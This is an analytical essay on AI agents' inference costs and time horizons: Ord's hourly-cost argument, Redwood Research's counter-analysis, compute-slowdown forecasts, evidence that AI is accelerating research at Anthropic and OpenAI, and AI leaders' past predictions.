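Spending per task can grow quickly without raising the hourly cost, which stays the same if horizons and spending both triple in a year. Ord suspected that spending had grown faster than horizons. Over seven years, the largest models' parameter counts had grown about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens generated per task about 100,000-fold, though efficiency gains had offset part of the added cost.

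METR's total spending on each model couldn't answer the question. METR runs a model until its performance levels off, and sometimes far beyond that point, so the total may be many times what the model needed. Ord turned instead to a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which plots several models' 50% horizons against the budget per task. Ord marked two points on each curve:

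- The sweet spot is the budget at which the hourly cost is lowest. Below it, the horizon grows faster than the budget, and above it, more slowly.
- The saturation point is where a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord uses it to mark the start of the plateau, and acknowledges that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

An invented model shows how the two points differ.

| Budget per task | 50% horizon | Cost per human hour |
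|---|---|---|
| $1 | 6 minutes | $10 |
| $4 | 1 hour | $4 |
| $16 | 2 hours | $8 |
| $160 | 2.5 hours | $64 |

Of these budgets, $4 is closest to the sweet spot. Raising the budget from $16 to $160 lengthens the horizon by only 25%, from 2 hours to 2.5, which is about the rate of return at the saturation point. Reporting only the 2.5-hour horizon would hide the tenfold increase in spending needed for the last half hour.

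The table below gives Ord's readings from the real chart. The last two columns are calculated from those readings, using the chart's rate of $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

| Model | Point on its curve | Cost per human hour | Budget per task | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | – | 0.3% |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 | – | 33% |
| Grok 4 | Start of the plateau | $13 | – | 11% |
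| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | about $10 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 | $240 | 100% |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 | 290% |

By these figures, GPT-5 needed about 25 times the budget to make its horizon 2.7 times longer. On tasks at its full horizon, o3 cost nearly three times as much as a person and failed half the time.

Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that unsustainable growth in inference compute was driving part of METR's trend. If so, practical uses of AI agents would lag increasingly far behind the horizons on the chart.

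This last claim holds only if hourly costs keep rising from one frontier model to the next. A constant gap between what is possible and what is affordable would only produce a constant delay. If the hourly cost of frontier models tripled every year while the price of a fixed capability fell fivefold, each year's best models would take about eight months longer to become affordable than the previous year's.

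### How firm were Ord's figures?

The table's most striking figures, those for OpenAI's models, are also its least reliable. METR estimated the cost of o3 and GPT-5 from the price of o1, an expensive older model. Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's models looked so much more expensive than Anthropic's and xAI's, and thought their true costs might be several times lower. If they were a fifth of the estimates, GPT-5 would have cost $24 an hour at its full horizon and o3 $70, both well below the human rate.

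A second METR chart, which measures usage in tokens instead of dollars, avoids this problem. Ord found that models with longer horizons also used more tokens on that chart, but OpenAI's reasoning models were closer to the rest. This supports the suspicion about prices, though the trend still appears in a weaker form.

Some curves also turn up sharply at the end because the models didn't submit their answers until the budget had nearly run out. Those models were presumably making progress during the apparent plateau, which makes the start of the real plateau hard to locate. Ord wanted METR to repeat the analysis with more models and verified prices, and to plot hourly cost against release date.

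Epoch AI raised a different objection, that Ord's comparison uses only models that were state of the art when they came out and so leaves out how much cheaper the same capability becomes afterwards. Even if o3 had cost $350 an hour, a fivefold annual fall in price would bring that down to $120 in about eight months. Ord had allowed for such a wait, so they disagree about whether it gets longer with each generation.

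### More compute per task, or longer tasks?

Whether a bigger bill is a problem depends on whether it comes from spending more on the same work or from taking on bigger tasks. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, by Ryan Greenblatt, applies this distinction to recent progress. The table shows two ways a hypothetical agent could move from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks.

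| | Task length | Human pay | Agent's cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $120 | $6 | 5% |
| New model, equally economical | 8 hours | $960 | $48 | 5% |
| New model, spending more per hour of work | 8 hours | $960 | $480 | 50% |

Both new models cost more to run than the old one. The first model's step to longer tasks can be repeated as often as capabilities allow without bringing its cost any closer to that of human labour, while another step like the second model's would raise the cost ratio to 500%. Greenblatt would count only the second case as inference scaling.

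On Greenblatt's account, the cost of human labor rises in a straight line with task length, since a task that takes twice as long costs twice as much in wages. The cost of AI agents follows a similar but lower line until they approach the limit of their abilities, when each further gain takes more and more compute. A better model mostly extends the cheap, straight part of the curve to longer tasks. One can therefore test whether progress depends on unsustainable spending by holding the ratio of AI cost to human cost fixed and checking whether the length of tasks AI can complete still grows.

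Ord would accept that test, because dividing cost by task length already removes the increase in cost that comes from longer tasks. Ord and Greenblatt disagree about what the data show. Greenblatt drew the curves from made-up numbers and only suspected that progress in 2025 had mostly followed this pattern. Some of the work behind AI systems' gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad was probably an exception, because it seems to have used much more compute relative to human cost.

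One reader objected that real engineering work is rarely as well specified as METR's tasks. An agent that doesn't know the codebase, the users or the organisation may try many wrong approaches, and its costs could grow faster than the length of the task. METR's data can't rule this out because its tasks have clear instructions and success criteria.

### The cost of successful runs

A later analysis on Redwood Research's blog tested the idea on METR's published data. It estimated the cost of each run by multiplying the number of tokens by the average of the model's input and output prices. For each model, it then looked at the tasks the model had completed that were between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as its 50% horizon. For current frontier models, the median cost ratio on these tasks was about 3%, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

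The other main test capped spending. A run counted as a success only if it solved the task and cost less than a set fraction of human pay. The probability of this is

chance of an affordable success = chance of success × chance that a successful run is affordable

If a model solves 70% of tasks of a certain length, and 80% of the successful runs are cheap enough, it has a 56% chance of succeeding affordably. The affordable horizon is the longest task length at which this chance is at least 50%.

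From 2024 onwards, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, or grew 12- to 16-fold a year, whether spending was uncapped or capped at 1/4, 1/8 or 1/32 of human cost. The strictest cap allowed only $3.75 for each hour of human work (1/32 of $120). It excluded some models and shortened the horizons of others, but had little effect on the growth rate. At an 80% success rate, the doubling time was also about three months at every cap.

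This is the strongest evidence against Ord's main conclusion. If developers had achieved longer horizons by letting the cost ratio rise, a fixed cap should have slowed the trend more and more as newer models reached it.

### Why the two methods disagree

Redwood Research's analysis also explains why Ord got much higher hourly costs. The budget on METR's chart is the most that an agent may spend on any one task, and most successful runs cost far less. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but its 50% horizon reached that range only when the budget exceeded $10.

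METR fits the horizon to results on tasks of all lengths, so when a larger budget lets a model finish a few tasks of four hours or more, the whole fitted curve moves to the right, including the point where it crosses 50%. On METR's newer task suite, these long tasks accounted for most of the increase in GPT-5's horizon at budgets above $10, from about 2 hours to about 3.5.

Suppose a four-hour task costs an agent $40, or $10 an hour, and success on similar tasks brings the model's 50% horizon to 1.6 hours. Ord's method divides the $40 budget by 1.6 hours, which gives $25 an hour, although no task cost more than $10 an hour.

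Redwood Research's analysis applied a version of Ord's method to the newer data and got hourly costs of $5 to $59, which were 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful runs near each model's horizon. The average cost of those runs was also much lower than the method's estimates. Because the size of the overestimate varied so much between models, the method could show a trend in hourly costs where there was none. Even the highest estimate is less than half of an engineer's hourly cost of $120, so the price problem alone may explain why some models had seemed as expensive as people.

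The chart still supports one of Ord's points. Each model's horizon levels off as its budget grows, and the last increases in horizon are very expensive. But developers have mostly avoided that part of the curve by releasing better models.

### What the 3% figure leaves out

The 3% figure is less certain than the flat trend. METR's data give only a total token count for each run, so the analysis had to assume roughly equal numbers of input and output tokens, which usually have different prices. It took most prices from OpenRouter, which resells access to many models. Its prices can differ from the developers' own, and were twice as high for Claude Sonnet 3.5. A few runs with known costs suggested the approximation was reasonable. METR also used different software to run different models, which affects how many tokens they need.

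The human times used in the ratio are uncertain too. If they were off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, the true ratio could be anywhere between 1.3% and 7%. If an employee who already knows the project needs only a quarter of the time that METR's newcomers took, a ratio of 3% becomes 12%.

Counting only successful runs may also favor cheaper tasks. A model fails about half the time on tasks near its horizon, and the tasks it fails may be the ones that would have needed the most tokens. Including failed runs raised the median cost ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were also expensive, but made little difference for most other models. Even including failed runs can't show what a success would have cost on tasks that no run solved.

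METR's token limits add to this selection effect. In AXRP's podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), recorded in September 2025, METR's David Rein gave the limit as about 8 million tokens. At an assumed average price of $5 per million, a run could cost at most about $40. That is 33% of a person's pay for a one-hour task but only 4% for an eight-hour task. METR would have stopped the agent long before its cost reached 50% of a person's pay for the eight-hour task, so a study of these runs could not have found a ratio that high. Redwood Research did find lower cost ratios in successful runs on longer tasks, but because of the limit, that finding provides almost no evidence about efficiency.

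The result for capped spending is more reliable. It is meant to show how far agents can get on a small budget, and a token limit can't make them look more capable than they are. Rein estimated that even on the longer tasks, agents cost at most a tenth as much as people with the relevant expertise. METR had not made cost a priority for that reason, but Rein expected very long tasks to become expensive and wanted to measure success rates and costs together when they did.

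Even when the token bill is low, an agent's failures can also cost an employer far more than its tokens do. Suppose an agent attempts a set of tasks at its 50% horizon for 3% of human cost, and people then do the half it failed. The total is 3% + 50% = 53% of the original wage bill, so the employer saves 47% rather than 97%. If checking each result takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do the task, the total rises to 63%. Doubling the agent's token use would add 3 percentage points, whereas raising its success rate to 80% would save 30.

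Retrying is cheap, but someone still has to recognise a success. In METR's tests, GPT-5 failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon on every attempt, and more attempts at the same budget would probably have helped little with those.

### Ord's later view

Ord took questions on the subject in February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). Ord did not address Redwood Research's cost data there, but described the December result more cautiously, as "weak evidence of a noisy trend" from limited data, which is a fair description of what the chart can support.

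Ord also explained that METR's results might not reveal a cost problem, because scores on a benchmark that doesn't account for cost can keep rising while inference gets too expensive. Ord therefore would not have been surprised to see horizons grow in 2026, partly through higher spending, and expected appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards. The rapid growth in horizons during 2026 is compatible with this view, but the growth under a fixed cost cap counts against it, at least for the models in Redwood Research's data, whose horizons were measured in hours. Models that can do a week's work could still have higher cost ratios.

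Participants in the same discussion also asked whether human pay is the right limit. Ben West, who co-led METR's original study of time horizons, pointed out that valuing tasks at an hourly wage assumes a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. If longer tasks are worth more than that, customers might accept a rising cost ratio. OpenAI had published charts in which its compute and revenue both tripled each year, and had argued that better models were bringing in the money to pay for more compute. Ord doubted that more compute had caused the revenue growth, and thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. Two matching curves from one company aren't enough to establish which caused which, and the charts don't show what customers would pay for any particular task.

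### Where agents become more expensive than people

METR has since measured cost curves directly, on a different kind of work. In July, METR (2026) introduced the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it. The measure suits problems with a continuous score, such as making a program faster, and includes the cost of experiments as well as tokens.

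METR estimated the cost of human progress in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR estimated that a further 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It based this on interviews with two leading contestants and a language model's estimates of the effort behind each record.

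Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with budgets of up to $10,000 each. When METR retested their solutions, it found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The results for the two best models depend heavily on assumptions about human costs.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
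|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Opus 4.8's final solution was about 1.5% faster than the starting point. METR's central estimate is that people would have charged about $3,750 for that speed-up, so an agent that spent the full $10,000 would have cost nearly three times as much. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of the speed-up, because some of the changes were fitted too closely to the contest's exact target.

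These results make AI agents look much worse than a cost ratio of 3% does, mainly because the work is different. A task in METR's time-horizon suite ends when the agent succeeds, but an optimisation problem has no set end, so the agent moves on to harder and harder improvements. METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, and that once an agent has used those up, running it again does not produce the same gain, whereas people can still find other kinds.

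Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs and tokens for only 10–30%, so forecasts based on token prices would miss most of the cost of this kind of work. METR thinks its setup was inefficient, because the agents had 32 chips available all the time and ran too many experiments. But it doubts that a cheaper setup would have produced a much larger speed-up.

Agents newer than those METR tested may do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* pointed out that the test left out several models that were already available, including Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says needs 26% fewer steps on average for similar performance. Within METR's test, the newer models kept improving roughly log-linearly as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 leveled off early.

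METR also says that budgets should matter little to how people read time horizons if an agent stops improving at a cost far below human pay, and much more if it is still improving as spending rises toward that level. The 3% estimate suggests that software agents have mostly stopped improving at costs far below human pay.

### How much could the unused budget buy?

If agents cost 3% of human pay, customers could spend about 33 times as much before an agent became as expensive as a person. Redwood Research's analysis treats this as a reserve that could make horizons grow faster than METR's trend. How much it is worth depends on how far the horizon lengthens with the budget. If the horizon grows in proportion to the budget raised to the power s, then

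increase in horizon = 33^s

At Ord's saturation point, s is 0.1, and spending 33 times as much lengthens the horizon by only about 40%. Greenblatt guessed that on work that is easy to check, eight times the compute might double the horizon over a wide range, which makes s one third. Spending 33 times as much would then multiply the horizon by about 3.2, or 1.7 doublings.

At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, those gains equal about two and six months of ordinary progress. Extra spending may help newer models more, since McFadyen and colleagues found that they often have steeper curves on tasks with tools. But customers can get these gains only once, and after that, longer horizons would again have to come from better models or cheaper compute.

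## What if compute growth slows, or AI speeds up its own research?

Extending METR's trend assumes that whatever has driven it will continue. But developers might stop expanding their computing power so quickly, or AI systems might do enough research to speed up the next generation. Capability gained per year at the frontier, measured by the time horizon or a capability index, could then level off or accelerate.

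### A model that ties task length to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower compute growth would do to METR's trend. Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(A × C)

If better algorithms let a developer get the same result with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency (A) has doubled. Researchers call the product of A and the amount of compute (C) effective compute.

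In the second equation, developers improve their algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute:

yearly change in A = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute used for experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

If E^λ grows faster than A^β, algorithms improve faster and faster until A^β catches up. The growth rate therefore settles where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means that

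growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

The last step uses two observations. METR's time horizon and OpenAI's compute for research and development have both grown at roughly constant rates. Within this model, that requires F to be a power law, so Y is proportional to (A × C)^γ for some constant γ. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, both grow at the same rate g, and

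growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The factors multiplying g are constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. The table applies the formula with the paper's values, γ = 0.454 and λ/β = 0.95.

| Compute growth per year | Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.7-fold | 15-fold | 6.8 months |
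| 2-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.9-fold | 13.6 months |

The doubling time in the first row is close to the seven months METR originally measured. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but each doubling of the horizon would take longer than the last.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the model is right, plotting horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for AI systems built with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models whose members differ mainly in training compute. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

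Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks. The trend flattened somewhat at the high end, possibly because Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, so some used their training compute less efficiently than others. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%. A curve with diminishing returns explained 97%, so some of the flattening may be real.

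The slope of 0.454 means that ten times more training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer. At that slope, effective compute has to grow about 14-fold a year for the horizon to grow 3.3-fold. Training compute grew roughly fourfold a year, which leaves about 3.5-fold for algorithmic progress. That agrees with Epoch AI's earlier estimate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

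"Algorithms" is also a broad label here, covering everything that makes training compute more effective. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, but the finding casts some doubt on the assumption that experimental compute alone determines how fast A grows, because collecting and filtering data also takes a lot of work by people or AI systems.

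### Delays under OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its historical rate, and that growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 level. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its past pace until 2028 and then slows.

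| Milestone | Delay compared with simply extending the trend |
|---|---|
| One-week horizon at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month horizon at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month horizon at 80% success | 7 years |

Slower compute growth delays distant milestones more than near ones, because more of the growth needed to reach them falls after 2028. If training compute has diminishing returns, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative.

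Horizons have since grown faster than in either version. If horizons double every seven months and reach one month in 2029, they should reach one week about 14 months earlier, in late 2027 or 2028. Faisal reported a one-week horizon in November 2026. That result tests the baseline but not the predicted slowdown, which was not due until 2028. With compute growing fourfold a year, the paper's slope gives a 3.6-month doubling time only if algorithms improve about 40-fold a year. Either algorithmic progress has become extraordinarily fast, or newer models gain more from effective compute than Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 did.

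### What the model leaves out

The compute figures include training and experiments but exclude inference. If a model completes longer tasks because it writes more tokens, the calculation attributes the gain to training compute or algorithms. The forecast therefore implicitly assumes that growth in token use per task will keep contributing as it did before 2025. If limited capacity or cost stopped that growth, horizons could lengthen more slowly even if training compute kept growing steadily.

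The main version also leaves out researchers, assuming that compute is the only bottleneck in finding better algorithms. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues add human labour in an appendix. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

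AI systems that do research could make effective labour grow much faster than headcount. The next table uses the appendix's equation and values, and adds a case in which labour grows tenfold every year. Each entry is the horizon's doubling time.

| | Labour grows 1.6-fold a year | Labour grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 4-fold a year | 8.6 months | 5.6 months |
| Compute grows 2-fold a year | 15.1 months | 7.7 months |

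If labour grew tenfold every year, horizons would grow faster with half the compute growth than they would with human staff and full compute growth. A single tenfold increase would speed up progress only temporarily, because ideas would then get harder to find again.

### Is Anthropic's research already moving faster?

The best evidence that AI is adding research labour at this sort of rate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and headcount. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their main conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Progress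 on AECI, Anthropic's capability index, was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

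Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore examine some of the evidence for faster progress, but very little of the evidence that AI caused it.

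If AI did cause it, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

1. Training compute and algorithms both contribute to capabilities. If each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, doubling the total means going from two units to four. Compute still supplies one, so algorithms must supply three. Cotra estimates that algorithms need to improve two to three times as fast as before.
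2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If they matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. Tripling it with the same compute takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the required increase is larger still, perhaps tenfold.

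Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure but may be too optimistic. Kwa (2026) instead used Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming each line was as good as before, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree.

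Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of progress through extra labour rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. Those claims would include the assumption in Whitfill and colleagues' main model. Davidson still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later, and notes that some algorithms may work only at larger training scales.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

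METR also found a sharp acceleration in data published by OpenAI's chief scientist in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

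Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses. The first falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026, and the second falls by 0.156 a year after that. Other fits give a recent rate four to ten times the earlier one. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take about five or six months at the new rate, or about three years at the old one.

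But capability indices show no matching break in early 2026, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. In a research note that December, three METR researchers suggested a possible explanation, which is that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens. A model that gets better at this can score higher on benchmarks while its pretraining loss barely changes, as happened with o1 and o3. If OpenAI's gains came mostly from better use of tokens before 2026 and more from pretraining since, the total could have grown steadily throughout.

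Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies use different datasets, so their losses aren't directly comparable.

### Explanations that don't need AI researchers

OpenAI's curve may have a more ordinary cause. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a new pretrained model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI solved its technical problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and then used chips it already had. This would explain a sudden break at least as well as AI-driven research does. If it is right, the fall in loss should slow once the backlog runs out.

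Measurement problems might also explain part of the break. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. GPT-4o also splits text into fewer, longer tokens than GPT-4 does, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the chart would understate progress before 2026 and exaggerate the later speed-up.

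In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic may simply have had its boom in reasoning training late. OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents, which were too weak at the time. Epoch AI estimates that overall progress accelerated by 90% in 2024, so the rate of progress can nearly double without AI doing the research.

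This account fits METR's view that other factors were important in late 2025, but it conflicts with its view of what is driving the pace now. METR's reasons for the second view are redacted.

The estimated size of Anthropic's speed-up also depends on the choice of models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that the AECI data fit quite well with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That would still be an increase in the underlying pace, but a smaller one than METR's central estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump could explain the data from public models alone, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out.

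### Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher

The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. By their definition, AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group also sees a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

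They estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. That matches METR's figures, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. They then use several methods to estimate a date.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much R&D is automated | Late 2027 |
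| Extend the growth in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of their existing model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

These methods agree less independently than the table suggests, because most of them rely on recent data from Anthropic and several ignore any further speed-up from automation. The February date is the weakest because it comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model. Before METR's report, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version. The date is later if those runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. Lifland and colleagues couldn't determine why their model had been wrong.

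Since METR's report, Davidson also expects full automation of AI research sooner, but is only moderately more confident that it would lead to an intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates until AI reaches superintelligence. An explosion would require the feedback loop, in which better models do more research that produces even better models, to speed up even with a fixed amount of compute. Davidson considers this far from inevitable, because a shortage of compute for experiments could slow the loop down.

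METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating over the next year. OpenAI's projected slowdown in compute growth begins around 2028, so the AI Futures forecast could come true before the slowdown has much effect. If automated research arrives later than that, the slowdown will matter much more.

### What a better base model does to the inference curve

Either outcome would change what a given amount of inference compute can achieve. The table compares the hypothetical model from the first section with two possible successors.

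| | Score with 10,000 tokens | Score with 100,000 tokens | Gain from ten times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35 | 50 | 15 |
| Successor that needs a tenth of the tokens | 50 | 65 | 15 |
| Successor with twice the slope | 50 | 80 | 30 |

Both successors score 15 points higher at 10,000 tokens with no extra spending per task. The first lets customers get the old results for less money, but a further tenfold increase in tokens adds no more points than it did before. The second doubles the gain from longer reasoning, so customers would have good reason to buy more of it.

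Slower compute growth would slow these improvements. Ord's older sources equate 100 times more training with about 1,000 times more inference. By that rule, 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute has the same effect as about 58 times more inference each year. Halving compute growth reduces this to about eight times. Eight times a year is still far more than the tenfold increase in tokens per task that chip supply might allow over three years. These estimates are very rough, but they suggest that better models would contribute more than longer answers even during a slowdown. A slowdown would also leave fewer new chips for serving customers.

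If AI speeds up research instead, effective compute could grow quickly without more chips. But research agents also use inference, so they would compete with customers for the same capacity. The number of tokens used per customer task could then level off while the best models improve faster than before.

Pretraining loss can't show which kind of successor a company has built. Shen and colleagues' chess experiments suggest that better pretraining makes reasoning training more productive, but under METR's December hypothesis, the ability to use more tokens is partly separate from loss. Running OpenAI's models from before and after February 2026 on the same tasks and token budgets would show whether better pretraining had shifted the inference curve or made it steeper.

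## What have AI company leaders predicted, and on what grounds?

AI companies know how much reasoning training their models received and how well their unreleased models perform, while outside forecasters have to estimate both. But company leaders' forecasts may also be influenced by their need to pay for chips, respond to rivals and persuade governments. Since September 2024, leaders and staff have made claims about reinforcement learning and inference, and there is now early evidence on whether some of them were right.

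### Amodei on the start of the curve

Shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that several companies could build good reasoning models only because reinforcement learning was new. Every developer still spent little on it, he wrote, so spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. Companies were quickly raising that spending to "hundreds of millions and billions".

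In the essay, Amodei assumes that each tenfold increase in spending will keep bringing a sizeable gain. To illustrate scaling in general, he imagined a $1 million model that solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model that solves 40% and a $100 million model that solves 60%. Each tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points. Going from $1 million to $1 billion takes only three tenfold increases, so if reasoning training follows the same pattern, its cheap gains will run out quickly. Amodei called the period a temporary "crossover point", which is consistent with slower gains later.

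At xAI, spending on reinforcement learning seems to have risen about as fast as Amodei expected. Less than six months after the essay, xAI had spent about $245 million on reinforcement learning for Grok 4, if that stage took half the chip time. No developer has disclosed spending billions on this stage for one model, and Anthropic's figures suggest it spent much less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a clarification that the total of under 10^26 FLOP for most Claude models released in 2026 includes reinforcement learning. At Grok 4's estimated cost per FLOP, 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $100 million, so reinforcement learning for those models probably cost less than that.

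Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that "most" doesn't rule out the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. A final training run also uses only part of a lab's compute. According to 机器之心, Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

Capabilities did improve faster around this time. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its capabilities index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. April 2024 was five months before OpenAI announced o1, so reasoning training may not explain all of the first acceleration.

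Amodei also predicted that the period in which several companies could produce good reasoning models would end rapidly as everyone scaled up. That hasn't clearly happened. Microsoft AI and Meta have since trained their own reasoning models, and a small DeepSeek model beat o3's ARC-AGI-1 score very cheaply. But DeepSeek's small models remain far behind GPT-6 on ARC-AGI-3. That comparison exaggerates the gap between the companies because GPT-6 is a flagship model, but some abilities evidently spread more slowly than others. The prediction assumed that followers would have to match the leaders' spending, and cheaper methods weaken that assumption.

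In the essay's boldest forecast, Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026–2027. He thought building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Publicly tested models had not reached that level by December 2026, with a year of the forecast period left. When Epoch AI tested models on its own work, none met the standard for an employee.

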